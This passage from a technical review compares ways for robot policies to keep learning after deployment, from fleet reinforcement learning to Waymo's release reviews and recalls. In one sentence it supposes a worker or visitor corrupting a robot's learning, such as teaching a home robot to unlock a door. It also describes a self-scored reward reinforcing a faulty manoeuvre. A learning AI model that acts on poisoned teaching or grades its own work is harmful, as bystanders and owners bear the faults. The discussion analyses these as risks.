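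To test retention, Singh and colleagues took a frozen π0 through five simulated environments in sequence and, after each environment, re-tested it on all the earlier ones. They compared CFAM with LoRA, which trains small weight matrices added beside the frozen ones, and with MemoryVLA, which gives a policy a memory of past episodes. All figures are in percentage points.

| Method | Backward transfer after environment 2 | After environment 5 | Average | Gain on environment 1 | Gain on environment 5 |
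|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFAM | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.5 | +14.2 | +12.4 |
| MemoryVLA | −1.2 | −5.7 | −3.5 | +8.3 | +5.1 |
| LoRA | −4.7 | −18.2 | −11.4 | +16.8 | +7.8 |

The paper's main comparison, −0.5 against −11.4, averages over the whole sequence, and LoRA's loss was much larger by the last environment. LoRA learned more than CFAM in the first two environments and less in the last three. Loss of plasticity could explain its shrinking gains, but the later environments may instead have suited it less.

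The developer reported this result from simulation, and part of it is unsurprising because field learning in CFAM cannot alter the frozen weights. The test therefore mainly shows that capsules rarely interfere with one another. LoRA used shared matrices for all five environments. Singh and colleagues did not test LoRA with replay or with separate matrices for each environment, and either would probably forget less. They also did not re-test the physical robots for lost skills after field learning.

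They exclude open-world novelty, meaning tasks unrelated to any stored skill. A robot that can grasp cups may extend that skill to a thermos, but it will not learn to open a valve. Even within this limit, the amount of learning on real robots is hard to judge. The paper reports that the success rate of individual skills rose by 13.9 points, but the success rate on whole tasks rose by only 1.8 to 2.4 points on five physical platforms. The arm, for example, went from 68.6% to 70.8%.

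CFAM is also designed to forget. Each capsule has a persistence value that shrinks by a fixed factor every cycle and rises again when the robot reuses the capsule successfully. If the factor were 0.99 and the deletion threshold a tenth of the starting value, an unused capsule would disappear after about 230 cycles. The software also merges very similar capsules. Deletion and merging keep the memory within a fixed size, but they could remove a skill that the robot needs only once a year, and a sequence of five environments is too short to test that.

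Very large pretrained policies also forgot in these experiments, although their spare capacity might be expected to reduce forgetting. π0 lost 18.2 points under LoRA in the simulated sequence. On the physical arm, a version of π0 trained on Skylark's own data fell from 59.2% to 52.6% after LoRA training on new variations of the tasks. Both results, like the EXPO-FT one, come from teams promoting a rival method, and a carefully tuned run that replays old data might do much better.

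### What on-device learning demands

Training a network takes far more memory than running it. Standard training stores four values per weight (the weight, its gradient and two running averages), which take 16 bytes in all. For π0's 3.24 billion weights, that is about 52 gigabytes before counting intermediate results, compared with about 6.5 gigabytes to run the network at half precision. The 2.8 million weights that Lee and colleagues added to π0 need only 45 megabytes for the same four values, which is one attraction of training a small part. Small walking policies are easier still to train, and the Go2 that adapted to weight plates on its legs did its four minutes of training on board. CFAM is designed to learn on the device, but Singh and colleagues have yet to measure this in the field. They do not report which computer each robot carried, how long it took to write a capsule, or whether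 the drone and the quadruped ran the language model that plans their tasks on board.

Energy is a smaller problem for short training sessions. Smith and colleagues give no figures, but if their laptop's graphics processor drew 100 watts, 20 minutes of training used about 33 watt-hours, or a third of a 100 watt-hour battery, not counting the motors. Eight hours of learning, as on the UR5, would use 800 watt-hours at the same rate, which is easy to supply to an arm plugged into the wall but impossible for a small walking robot away from its charger.

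The reward has to be correct without a person checking it, and the diving A1 shows what happens when it isn't. PARTS counts a LEGO grasp as a success only if the brick rises at least 5 cm and fresh camera images show the gripper holding it for a full second. Few household tasks have such a clear test. A wrong score also does more lasting damage in a robot that learns. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that CFAM could store a faulty movement as a success and then reuse it, but have not measured how often this happens.

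Failures are a necessary part of the method. *WorldSample* (2026) describes the resources that physical trial and error consumes as the fundamental obstacle to reinforcement learning on real arms. With a multi-fingered hand, according to *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), every exploratory mistake takes up robot time, requires a reset and means someone must attend to the hardware. It lets a person take over before a serious failure and trains a network to predict these takeovers, so that the robot keeps using each one as a warning. *UniIntervene* (2026) uses a second learned policy for most of these takeovers and reports 57% fewer human interventions than earlier methods.

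Q-Planning improved at cup stacking over five rounds of 20 attempts. If success rose steadily from 40% to 90%, about 40 of the 100 attempts failed. That is acceptable with plastic cups in a laboratory, but few households would accept it with their own glasses. A fleet with one shared policy, such as the sixteen robots of Wang and colleagues, could divide the same 100 attempts so that each robot failed only two or three times.

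## Learning While Deploying: sixteen robots and one central learner

Wang and colleagues used the pooled experience of sixteen robots to train one VLA policy, built on π0.5, for eight tasks. The robots are AgiBot G1s, each with two seven-jointed arms, two grippers and three cameras. They all run the same policy, and a central computer trains it.

### From the robot to the learner and back

The learner trains on 652.5 hours of stored data before the robots start. About half of it is demonstrations. Another 128 hours come from earlier policies' attempts, successful or not, and 188 hours are "play", in which a person steers the robot into situations where it tends to fail. About a third of the data shows failure, which the critic can learn from.

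Each robot then attempts its task with its current copy of the policy while an operator watches and takes over if necessary. After each attempt, the robot uploads the whole episode, labeled as a success or failure. If the operator took over, the record contains the operator's commands in place of the policy's. The learner draws about half of each training batch from the stored data and half from the new episodes. Every 50 training steps, it broadcasts new weights, which each robot loads after finishing its current attempt.

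In an eight-hour run of this system, a new episode typically became available for training 41 seconds after it ended, and new weights reached a robot 38 seconds after release. One robot's mistake can therefore influence the other fifteen within minutes. The system transfers episodes and weights using *SOP*, which works with any learning method.

The first stage trains all the policy's weights. Once the robots are running, the learner freezes the vision-language network and updates only the action expert, which holds about a tenth of the weights. This saves computation and limits forgetting by preserving what the larger network learned in pretraining. However, the robots' experience in service cannot change the features the policy extracts from an image or an instruction.

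### A value for every second from one label per attempt

The reward r is 1 when an attempt ends in success and 0 at all other times. Making tea takes about four minutes and 7,200 commands, but the learner receives only a single label at the end, so the critic has to estimate which commands mattered.

It does this for chunks of 30 commands, which last one second. Q(s, a) is the estimated value of chunk a in state s, where s includes the camera images and the instruction. Training moves Q towards the target

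y = r + γ³⁰ V(s')

where s' is the state one second later, V(s') is its value and γ is 0.9999. For the last chunk of a successful attempt the target is practically 1. The chunk before it gets 0.997 times the value of the state it led to, and in this way value spreads back towards the start. As Wang and colleagues point out, a failure late in tea making may originate in a poor grasp much earlier. If such grasps usually end in failure, the states that follow them acquire a low value, and the critic marks the grasp down although nobody labelled it.

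For the long tasks in the stored data, the value target spans ten one-second chunks, because value spreads slowly when it moves back one chunk at a time. Online, the target spans only one chunk, because ten seconds of data could mix the policy's actions with an operator's.

The discount also rewards speed. A success four minutes away counts for 0.49 and one three minutes away for 0.58.

V(s') could simply be the average score of the actions recorded in similar states. Suppose that seven of ten recorded grasps were clumsy, with a score of 0.3, and three were good, with a score of 0.8. The average is 0.45, which undervalues the state, since a better policy would choose the good grasp. Searching all possible actions for the highest score would go too far the other way, because critics tend to overrate actions they have no data on. Wang and colleagues instead train a network to predict the whole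 distribution of scores among recorded actions, and take a quantile of it:

V(s) = the τ-quantile of Q(s, a) over recorded actions a

In the example, a τ of 0.6 gives 0.3 and a τ of 0.85 gives 0.8. The starting τ is 0.6 for the stored data and 0.9 online. The software lowers τ wherever predicted scores are widely spread, because high scores are less reliable there.

Four hours of online training raised the average score on the long tasks from 0.79 to 0.91 with the critic that predicts a distribution, but only from 0.72 to 0.78 with a conventional critic that predicts a single number.

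### How the critic changes the policy

Training aims for a policy π_new that satisfies

π_new(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a) / λ)

Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy trained only to imitate demonstrations. Chunks with a high score become more likely, but one that π_ref would almost never produce stays rare even if the critic overrates it. With λ at 2, the weighting favors a chunk scored 0.9 over one scored 0.4 by a factor of 1.28. This preference is mild, but it applies to each of the about 240 chunks in a four-minute task. Q-Planning, in the previous section, used the same exponential to average a few proposals while the robot was running, whereas here the preference becomes part of the policy's weights.

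The learner uses the critic's gradient, ∇Q, which gives the direction in which to change each number in a chunk to raise the chunk's score. If closing the gripper slightly further would make success more likely, the gradient is positive for the gripper's number. But the action expert refines a chunk in several passes, and sending the gradient back through all of them at once is unstable and takes a lot of computation.

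A method called Q-learning with Adjoint Matching breaks the problem up. The learner runs the reference policy from random numbers to a finished chunk, computes the gradient there, and traces it back along the path. This yields a correction p_w for each stage w of the refinement, and at the final stage the correction equals ∇Q / λ. The action expert then trains towards

f_new = f_ref + ½ σ_w² p_w

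where f is the direction in which the network changes the chunk at stage w, and σ_w is a number fixed in advance for that stage. Every stage has its own target, so the training resembles ordinary imitation, with targets that the critic has shifted.

### Four hours of practice

Four of the eight tasks were grocery shop tasks: restocking a shelf, returning a misplaced item, filling a freezer that has a door, and loading an open cooler. The other four (making tea, making fruit juice, mixing cocktails and packing shoes) take three to five minutes each. Four robots shared the grocery tasks, and three worked on each of the longer ones. In four hours, the robots collected about 60 robot-hours of experience.

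Wang and colleagues compared the result with plain imitation and with two other ways of using robot experience, HG-DAgger and RECAP. In HG-DAgger, an operator takes over when the robot errs, and the policy learns to imitate the corrections. RECAP, which comes from a different company, is explained below.

| Training | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
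| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Learning While Deploying, stored data only | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Learning While Deploying, after four hours online | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Trained evaluators assigned these scores, marking each grocery attempt as a success or a failure. For a long task, they gave each of its five to eight steps 1 point for a clean success, 0.5 for a small flaw or a single retry, and 0 for failure, then took the average. A score of 0.91 for making tea therefore does not mean that 91% of attempts succeeded. If a task had six steps and each succeeded 91% of the time, independently of the others, all six would succeed in only 57% of attempts. The overall 0.95, which the paper calls a success rate, averages these two measures. The table also has no trial counts or error margins, so the small differences on the grocery tasks may mean little.

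The gains on long tasks are much larger, but the competing methods differed in more than how often they updated. RECAP collected two rounds of about 60 robot-hours, twice as much new experience as the others, but it did not train on the play data or the old failures. The best evidence for learning during deployment is the rise from 0.79 to 0.91 within the same method. That gain includes the effect of the operators' corrections, which the experiment did not measure separately. The robots also finished long tasks about 24 seconds sooner on average than under plain imitation.

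The system did not test an updated policy before the robots used it. It checked that every episode arrived and that all the training machines used the same data, but not how the new policy behaved. Robots waited until the end of an attempt to switch policies, which prevented a change in mid-pour but didn't stop a bad version from starting the next attempt. The operators were the remaining safeguard. Wang and colleagues list the lack of any explicit treatment of safety as a limitation of their method. They scored the policy at the end of training, but not the versions that controlled the robots during the four hours.

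### Training in rounds: π∗0.6 and RECAP

Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π0 and π0.5, updates its policy far less often. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method that alternates between collecting data and training. The robots run one fixed version of the policy for a whole round. The learner then trains a new version on all the data collected so far, and the robots use it in the next round.

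RECAP labels actions as positive or negative instead of using a gradient with respect to the action. Its value network predicts how many steps remain until the task succeeds, and learns to give failed attempts a very low value. Suppose the network predicts 400 remaining steps, the robot takes 50, and the network then predicts 320. The robot is 30 steps further along than expected, so the actions in that stretch have an advantage of +30. Actions above a threshold get the text label "Advantage: positive" and the rest get "Advantage: negative". Operators' corrections always get the positive label. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. In deployment it always receives the positive label, so it reproduces the better behavior it has learned.

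This is simpler and probably more stable than following a critic's gradient, but it provides less information. A label can mark a grasp as poor but doesn't show which way to move the fingers, as a gradient does.

Amin and colleagues start each round from the pretrained network instead of the previous round's version, which they found prevents the policy from drifting over several rounds. Wang and colleagues' learner continues from its latest weights throughout a session and uses the frozen reference policy to limit drift.

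On the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, RECAP more than doubled successes per hour and at least halved the failure rate. One policy made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. Another folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours, and a third assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. Each policy was trained further on its own kind of task, while the sixteen AgiBot robots shared one policy for all eight tasks.

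Because the weights stay fixed during a round, a company has time to test a new version before its robots use it. But the robots also keep making known mistakes until the round ends. Amin and colleagues found that a single round often produced a large improvement, which suggests that rapid updates are not essential when the task stays the same.

### Ninety-six robots without new demonstrations

Both systems rely on operators skilled enough to take over mid-task. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) drops this requirement for the later part of training. Its method, Collective Experience Learning, starts from a π0 policy already trained on demonstrations and operators' corrections. From then on, people reset the scene, watch for danger and label each attempt as a success or a failure.

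There is no critic. The policy imitates successful attempts from the whole fleet, and the failures determine which parts of them it practises most. When a robot fails, the software takes up to three seconds of observations from just before the end of the attempt. It searches the successful attempts of all the robots for stretches that look similar and keeps the ten best matches. Each action chunk in the successful attempts has a priority w, which changes after every search:

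w' = 0.88w + overlap

The overlap measures how much of the chunk lies inside the matched stretches. Higher-priority chunks appear more often in training, and a chunk's priority declines if later failures no longer point to that part of the task.

The policy improved only with the search. Sixteen robots practised packing a phone and its accessories into a box, starting from a policy that succeeded 79.2% of the time. With the search, the success rate rose to 86.7%. When the policy imitated successes without the search, the rate fell to 64.2%, so a policy can get worse by copying its own successes.

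Yu and colleagues tested every policy on two robots that had contributed no training data, with 60 attempts on each. The table gives the success rate before this stage and after practice by fleets of different sizes.

| Task | Before | 2 robots | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 98.3% | – | 96.7% | 99.2% | 99.2% | – | – | – |
| Folding T-shirts | 85.8% | – | 83.3% | 94.2% | 98.3% | – | – | – |
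| Charging a phone | 60.0% | 40.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% | 97.5% | – | – | – |
| Assembling a stool | 81.7% | – | – | 75.0% | 92.5% | 93.3% | – | – |
| Packing a phone | 79.2% | – | 50.8% | 70.8% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 98.3% |

The smallest fleet ended with a lower success rate than its starting policy on every task. The drop could be due to chance for flowers and T-shirts, but it was 28 points for packing a phone. Yu and colleagues suggest that a small fleet's successes are too few and too similar to cover the failures it encounters. For comparison, six people operating the robots by remote control packed the phone correctly in 75% of attempts, with individual rates from 25% to 95%.

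A larger fleet also gathered more data, since every robot practised for the same length of time. The 96 robots worked for about 660 robot-hours in total, and at that rate four robots would have worked for fewer than 30. The experiment therefore cannot show whether four robots practising for a week would have done as well. The benefit of extra robots shrinks as the success rate approaches 100%. Going from 64 to 96 robots removed four failures out of 120. *SOP* reports that performance grows almost linearly with the number of robots, but this can only hold while there is plenty left to improve.

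Yu and colleagues also varied the time between updates, with sixteen robots packing phones, and found that more frequent updates were not always better. New weights every 500 training steps gave 86.7%, every 1,500 steps 80.0% and every 100 steps 75.0%. They suggest that very frequent updates leave too little experience from each version. Each setting had only one training run, so part of the difference may be luck. The result also does not mean that 50 steps was too few for Wang and colleagues, who used a different learning method.

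Robots in a large fleet rarely work at the same pace. In the 96-robot run, one of the robots broke down every 22 minutes on average, and the time between attempts varied widely. Yu and colleagues replayed the recorded timings as if each update had to wait for one episode from every robot, and found that the fleet would have completed only a third as many episodes. In the actual run, the other robots kept working when one broke down, and the fleet lost 1.3% of robot time to breakdowns.

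The robots sent their camera images over a dedicated line to 48 data-centre processors, which trained the policy and computed the actions. Because the robots did not store the policy, an update took effect without anything being installed on them. The fleet finished about 24 attempts a minute, and a person still had to judge each one and reset the scene.

### One policy for many robots

Pooling helps most with rare failures. Suppose a fault occurs once in 200 attempts and each robot makes 20 attempts a day. A single robot encounters the fault about once every ten days, while a fleet of 96 encounters it nearly ten times a day.

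Training on several robots also prevents a policy from fitting one machine too closely. In the earlier stage, where operators corrected the robots, Yu and colleagues trained some policies on a single robot. Success on the two test robots fell from 15.8% to 0.8% on the phone-charging task and from 63.3% to 1.7% on the stool task. When they trained on four robots instead, success was 59.2% and 80.0%. Even robots of the same model differ. With a policy trained on eight robots' corrections, one test robot charged the phone in 43 of 60 attempts and the other in 28. After sixteen robots had practised on their own, the two succeeded 58 and 59 times.

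Each single-robot policy may have worked well on the robot that trained it, but these tests did not measure that. A manufacturer needs a policy that transfers to other machines, while the owner of one robot only needs it to work on that robot in their own kitchen.

A shared policy minimises the average error over the fleet, and an unusual robot has little weight in that average. Suppose that 95 healthy arms need a command of 2 cm for a movement, and one arm with a worn joint needs 4 cm. If the policy cannot distinguish the arms, the command with the smallest average squared error is 2.02 cm, which gives the worn arm 1% of the extra 2 cm it needs. In the 96-robot run, two robots succeeded in most of their attempts and two others failed in most of theirs, although all of them used the same policy. Wear is only one possible reason, since the workstations and the operators' scene resets also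 differed.

Preferences, such as which way up a household wants its cups, raise the same problem. The shared policy needs information identifying the household it is in, and more data from other households will not help. Wang and colleagues introduce their system with the example of a kitchen with a slightly too high counter and a transparent cocktail shaker. But their experiment scored the policy by task, so it does not show how well the policy would fit a particular kitchen.

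Learning on the robot also confines a bad update to one machine, whereas a central update spreads it to the whole fleet, which makes testing each version more important. The robot doesn't have to upload its recordings either. One phone-packing episode takes up 1.58 gigabytes, much of it video, and each robot produced one about every four minutes. Uploading an episode over a home connection at 20 megabits a second would take more than ten minutes. A household robot that sent recordings to a central learner would have to compress them heavily or send only a few, and its owner may not want video of the kitchen to leave the house.

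Test-time adaptation could recover some of the lost fit. A fleet could share one policy for the skills, while each robot corrects for its own joints with something like RoboAda's outer loop. The worn arm would then double its commands without affecting the other 95. Neither fleet experiment tried this combination. The central learner would have to separate the local correction from the rest of each recorded command, or it would train the healthy robots on movements meant for a worn one.

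## Why commercial robots ship with fixed policies

The sixteen AgiBot robots loaded new, untested weights every few minutes. Companies whose robots work among the public are more cautious. The best-documented case is Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, because US regulators publish its reports of software faults. In early 2026, its cars gave more than 400,000 driverless rides a week in six US metropolitan areas.

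### What changes in a Waymo car between releases

Waymo trains its driving networks away from the cars, in two loops described in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). In the inner loop, the networks drive in a simulator and learn from rewards and penalties. In the outer loop, a separate model called the Critic searches logs of real trips for poor driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives for those moments, trains the networks on them and tests the retrained networks in simulation.

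The largest networks cannot run in a car, so Waymo uses them as teachers for smaller "student" networks, which learn to reproduce their output and run in the cars. If one car trained its own student network, the next release would presumably overwrite what that network had learned, unless the teacher had learned it too.

The map is the main thing that changes in the meantime. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes detailed maps that the company updates continuously. The car uses the map as another input alongside its cameras, lidar and radar. In the notation of the first section, a map edit changes h but not θ. Riders can also choose a few settings, such as a custom honk to help them find the car. Neither post describes how Waymo calibrates each car's sensors.

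New Waymo software has to pass three layers of review, according to Peña's *Written Testimony* (2026) to a US Senate committee. First, the leads of twelve evaluation methods compare the system with acceptance criteria in their own fields. A steering committee of senior managers then combines their findings and makes a recommendation. Finally, a safety board made up of the chief safety officer (Peña himself), the chief product officer and one of the two chief executives makes the decision. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) argues that multiple methods are needed because no single measure can establish a car's safety.

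Peña told the senators that Waymo issues no software update without this review. A car that rewrote its own weights would break that rule, though he did not discuss that possibility. This is the company's own account, from testimony in which Peña also asked Congress for a national law on driverless cars. The recall reports describe in more detail how the process works when something goes wrong.

### Recalls by software update

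On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a stopped school bus, then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote for NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, attributes this to a software release dated 20 August. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how they predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software in some cars determined that they were blocking the school bus, and they moved off to clear its path.

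Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in the rate of such events. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next scheduled release. After validating the correction, Waymo installed it in stages on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, two weeks after the last car was updated, the company decided to call the update a recall. By then the fault had led to twelve traffic citations and no collisions.

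Central updates introduced this fault and delivered the intended fix. If Waymo followed its normal process, the August release had passed all three layers of review. The last car received the correction 56 days after the first known event.

The correction may not have worked. Another Waymo car passed a school bus that was loading students in Austin on 12 January 2026, according to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). NHTSA later opened an inquiry into the recall because most of the incidents had occurred after the remedy date, as Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports. The agency has to establish whether the old fault survived or the later incidents have other causes.

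A second recall concerned motorway roadworks, and this time the problem did not come from a single software release. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 cars and software dating back to March 2022. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved its handling of closures. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between the cones into lanes under construction, and Waymo restricted motorway driving again. It began installing new software on 16 June, started to resume motorway trips on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June.

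For those weeks, the company relied mainly on limiting where the cars could go. It did the same when its software proved capable of driving into standing water on faster roads. NHTSA records that Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April 2026, while it was still developing a permanent remedy. An operator can therefore respond to a fault within days without retraining anything, but it has to offer less service.

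Waymo's problems with roadworks also continued after the update meant to fix them. California barred Waymo from the state's motorways in November 2026 after repeated incidents in construction zones, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo stopped motorway driving across the country and announced two further recalls, one for closed lanes and one for junctions where police direct traffic.

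### A warehouse robot, a humanoid and a home robot

Evidence on other kinds of robots is thinner. Nomagic, which supplies warehouse robots, has deployed VLA policies at customers' sites inside what it calls a harness, its older, conventionally programmed software that catches errors and enforces safety limits. In Fortune's *Nomagic's new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success* (2026), the company says it needs 99.9% reliability and admits that its VLAs do not reach that alone. A robot handling 500 objects an hour would fail once every two hours at 99.9% reliability and ten times an hour at 98%.

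Nomagic's chief executive, Kacper Nowicki, added that the AI inside the harness "keeps getting better". It is unclear from his statement whether he meant new versions from a central trainer or learning at the customer's site, how Nomagic tests a new version, or how many warehouses receive it at once. One reason for caution is that a policy that changed every day might fail in ways the harness does not check for, since engineers write its checks for the failures they know about.

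Boston Dynamics describes a similar cycle for legged robots. The company and the Toyota Research Institute trained its Atlas humanoid with large behaviour models, which are single networks trained on many tasks. According to Design World's *Robotics Handbook 2025* (2025), Boston Dynamics considers it necessary to collect data from remote operation and simulation, train policies and then test whether they work. This describes how the company makes a policy, but not what a robot at a customer's site stores between releases or how it receives a new version. Nguyen and colleagues' finding that most humanoids run frozen policies is stronger evidence about general practice, although it is a survey's judgement rather than a manufacturer's release record.

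NEO, a humanoid home robot from 1X, costs $20,000 to buy or $499 a month to rent. Homes vary so much that even a fixed policy is hard to test. 1X (2025) estimated that trying every policy it had trained across the situations a home can present "would take several lifetimes", so it built a world model to compare policies before physical tests.

### NEO's claim to learn on its own

In January, 1X (2026) issued a press release headed "NEO's Starting to Learn On Its Own". An owner gives NEO an instruction by voice or text, and the robot attempts the task even if its training contained no example of it. 1X also claims that the new system lets NEO collect its own data and master new abilities on its own.

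According to the company's technical post from the same day, 1X started with a video-generating network of 14 billion weights, already trained on internet video (1X, 2026). It trained this network further on 900 hours of first-person human video and then on 70 hours of robot data. A second network, trained on 400 hours of robot data, computes which movements would take NEO from one frame of video to the next. When an instruction arrives, a server generates a short video of NEO doing the task, the second network converts the video into movements, and the robot carries them out.

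None of these steps changes the networks' weights. If NEO opens a sliding door for the first time, it applies what the networks learned in training, and a second attempt starts from the same weights. The networks that produce the plan run on a server, which takes 11 seconds on several graphics processors to generate five seconds of video, plus another second to extract the movements. If planning and movement did not overlap, NEO would stand still about 70% of the time.

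1X ran each of its main tasks 30 times. NEO never succeeded at drawing a smiley face or pouring cereal. In a separate test, it pulled a tissue from a box in 30% of attempts. This rose to 45%, without any learning, when the system generated eight videos and the robot executed the best one.

In the post, 1X describes a cycle in which NEO's own experience would refine the policy, but reports no policy that had gone through it. The company closes by saying it looks forward to a future in which NEO can teach itself. In January, 1X therefore demonstrated a centrally trained policy that can attempt unfamiliar tasks. Learning from NEO's own attempts was a plan, and 1X does not specify whether it would happen in the home or on the company's computers.

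### Robots that workers correct

Reimagine Robotics has a better claim to be an exception. Former leaders of Google DeepMind's applied robotics team founded the company, which came out of stealth in August 2026. Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that ‘learn on the job’* (2026) reports that a factory worker shows the robot a task, watches it try and corrects it on the spot. Hoefnagel (2026), in *Reimagine Robotics emerges from stealth mode with technology enabling robots to learn*, adds that the workers need no programming knowledge. The company told IT Brief UK that factories are already starting to use its robots.

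The robot's behaviour clearly changes on site, but it is harder to establish what the correction changes inside it. The software might store the worker's demonstration and replay it with adjustments, as CFAM does with its capsules. It might give the demonstration to a frozen network as an example, which would be in-context learning. Or it might train some weights, on the robot or on a server. If the robot keeps the new skill, storing the demonstration for replay and training weights both count as online learning, and so does in-context learning once the example is part of a lasting store.

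IT Brief New Zealand reports that in one project the time to prototype and test a new behaviour fell from about a day to about ten minutes. That speed doesn't show whether the robot stored a demonstration or trained a network. Ten minutes is ample for storing a demonstration, but PARTS needed only 17 minutes of practice to train its small correction networks. The ten-minute figure comes from the company and describes development work, in which people and robots adjusted a process together. It does not measure how reliably a finished skill runs over a month of production.

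This arrangement avoids some difficulties that other makers face. The worker knows what a correct result looks like, so the robot does not have to score itself. The worker also sees the first attempt and can stop it, and so acts as an update gate for the new skill. But watching one task does not show whether the correction has damaged the robot's older skills, so someone would have to re-test those separately.

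### Reasons with evidence behind them

Waymo says pooled data is valuable, and credits its cycle of logging, retraining and validation with allowing it to deal with rare events systematically. The school-bus fault led to twelve citations among 3,067 cars in about seven weeks, so fewer than one car in 250 received one. There were more events than citations, but many cars probably never made the mistake, and a car that learned only from its own trips would have had little to learn from. Waymo noticed the problem because it could measure the rate across the fleet.

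The second documented reason is testing. Using twelve methods, a steering committee and a safety board to approve a policy is practical when one decision covers 3,000 cars. If each car learned separately for a week, the company would have 3,000 slightly different policies and would need another way to approve them. 1X has the same problem and far fewer resources for testing. Neither company presents this as an argument against learning on the robot, but both document testing that they could not repeat for every machine.

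A fixed release also lets the operator combine driving records from different cars. Waymo reports five times fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar roads. This comparison uses data from the whole fleet because no single car has driven far enough to support it. It is weaker evidence about the current software, since the cars covered that distance under many releases and one release can introduce a new fault, as the August 2025 update did.

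Learning by trial and error can be dangerous on a deployed robot. Waymo uses reinforcement learning, but in what it calls a "safe and controlled simulated environment". In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo executive points out that nobody can reboot the physical world after an error. He was criticising rivals that rely on a single network to turn camera images into steering, but his point also applies to cars that learn in service. It is strongest against learning that requires deliberate experiments. A robot that learns only from a person's demonstrations and corrections need not try anything new near bystanders, although it may still behave unexpectedly after the update.

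One reason commercial robots ship with fixed policies is that they lack a reliable reward to learn from once deployed. Behdin and colleagues, who favour learning after deployment, give the example of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. A factory can surround it with instruments that score every situation, but in a home the feedback is sporadic at best. They also warn that a failing sensor can report misleading observations and so corrupt the learning signal.

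Online learning could have reinforced the school-bus fault, in which the cars moved off because their software wrongly concluded that they were blocking the bus. If a car had trained itself with a reward for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, and had computed that reward from the same predictions, it would have scored each of these manoeuvres as a success and become more likely to repeat them. Waymo gives a similar reason for having a separate Critic, without which the driving software "risks 'grading its own homework'". The Critic evidently did not prevent the faulty release, so a separate evaluator reduces this problem but does not remove it.

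Computing power is another documented constraint. Waymo's teacher models are too large to run in its cars, and 1X runs its model on a server even just to produce actions. Training on board would need several times more memory than running the model, as discussed in the section on learning on the robot.

### Reasons that have to be inferred

A fixed policy makes accidents easier to investigate. Waymo could trace the school-bus fault to its 20 August release because its cars had received the same change and had behaved differently before it. It could also identify every affected car from its software records. If each car had been changing its own weights, engineers would have needed a copy of the weights from the moment of each incident to reproduce what the car did.

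A recall like Waymo's depends on knowing which software version was in which car. This is a plausible reason for freezing policies, but neither Waymo's posts nor Peña's testimony gives it. A learning robot could also keep a record of its versions by saving its weights at every change. This would take storage, but each copy is small if the robot trains only a small correction. Behdin and colleagues, by contrast, recommend that developers treat saved versions of a policy as evolving instead of as numbered releases.

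Liability may also favor fixed policies. When one company trains the software, approves it and owns every car, responsibility for a fault is fairly clear. If warehouse staff taught a robot a movement that later injured someone, the maker, the warehouse and the worker could blame one another. Makers' lawyers have probably thought of this, but the same Waymo documents do not mention liability as a reason for fixing the policy. A later section covers the legal duties.

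Bad data can be accidental or deliberate. There is some documentation of the accidental kind, as Behdin and colleagues describe a failing sensor, and Singh and colleagues raise the concern that CFAM could store a faulty movement as a success. Deliberate sabotage of a commercial robot's learning is more speculative, but a bored worker could teach a robot to drop parts, or a visitor could teach a home robot to unlock the door when asked. Central training is also vulnerable, since one corrupted batch of data could affect every robot in the fleet, but it lets the maker filter the data and test the result before deploying it.

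### The argument that a frozen policy is unsafe too

Behdin and colleagues accept that some policies can stop learning. A checkers program that has solved the game cannot improve its results. Their argument concerns what they call measurable deployment, in which the agent lacks the capacity, time or data to find the best possible policy and still receives a trustworthy reward after release.

One argument for online adaptation is that the world is more complicated than an agent can represent, so no policy within the agent's reach is best in every situation it will meet. An agent that keeps using its reward to find where its policy falls short can therefore do better than one that has settled on a policy, which means that the best agents never stop learning.

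Behdin and colleagues add that the world keeps changing, both through the wear, new goals and unfamiliar situations described in the first section and through the agent's own actions. On this view, a frozen policy either performs worse over time or needs people to intervene, and both carry risks. They conclude that fixed policies are not a viable safer alternative.

Waymo's recalls support part of this. Over several months, its cars repeatedly drove into construction zones in different places while running software the company had tested and approved. But the school-bus fault came from a policy change that was meant to improve one behaviour and damaged another, despite simulation and three layers of review before release. Learning on each car would allow many more changes with less review of each.

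The formal argument also depends on the chosen measure of performance, because Behdin and colleagues define the best agent as the one that scores highest on it. If the measure counts only completed trips or successful grasps, an agent that keeps learning will often score highest. But a maker also wants evidence, before the robot acts, that its behaviour is acceptable. If the measure penalises untested behaviour, an agent that learns for a while, then stops and waits for approval, may score higher.

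### The Rusting Pendulum

The experiment behind their claim is the rusting pendulum from the first section, a simulated rod that hangs from a motorised hinge. The agent has to swing the rod upright and keep it there. In each time step, the rod's angular speed ω changes by

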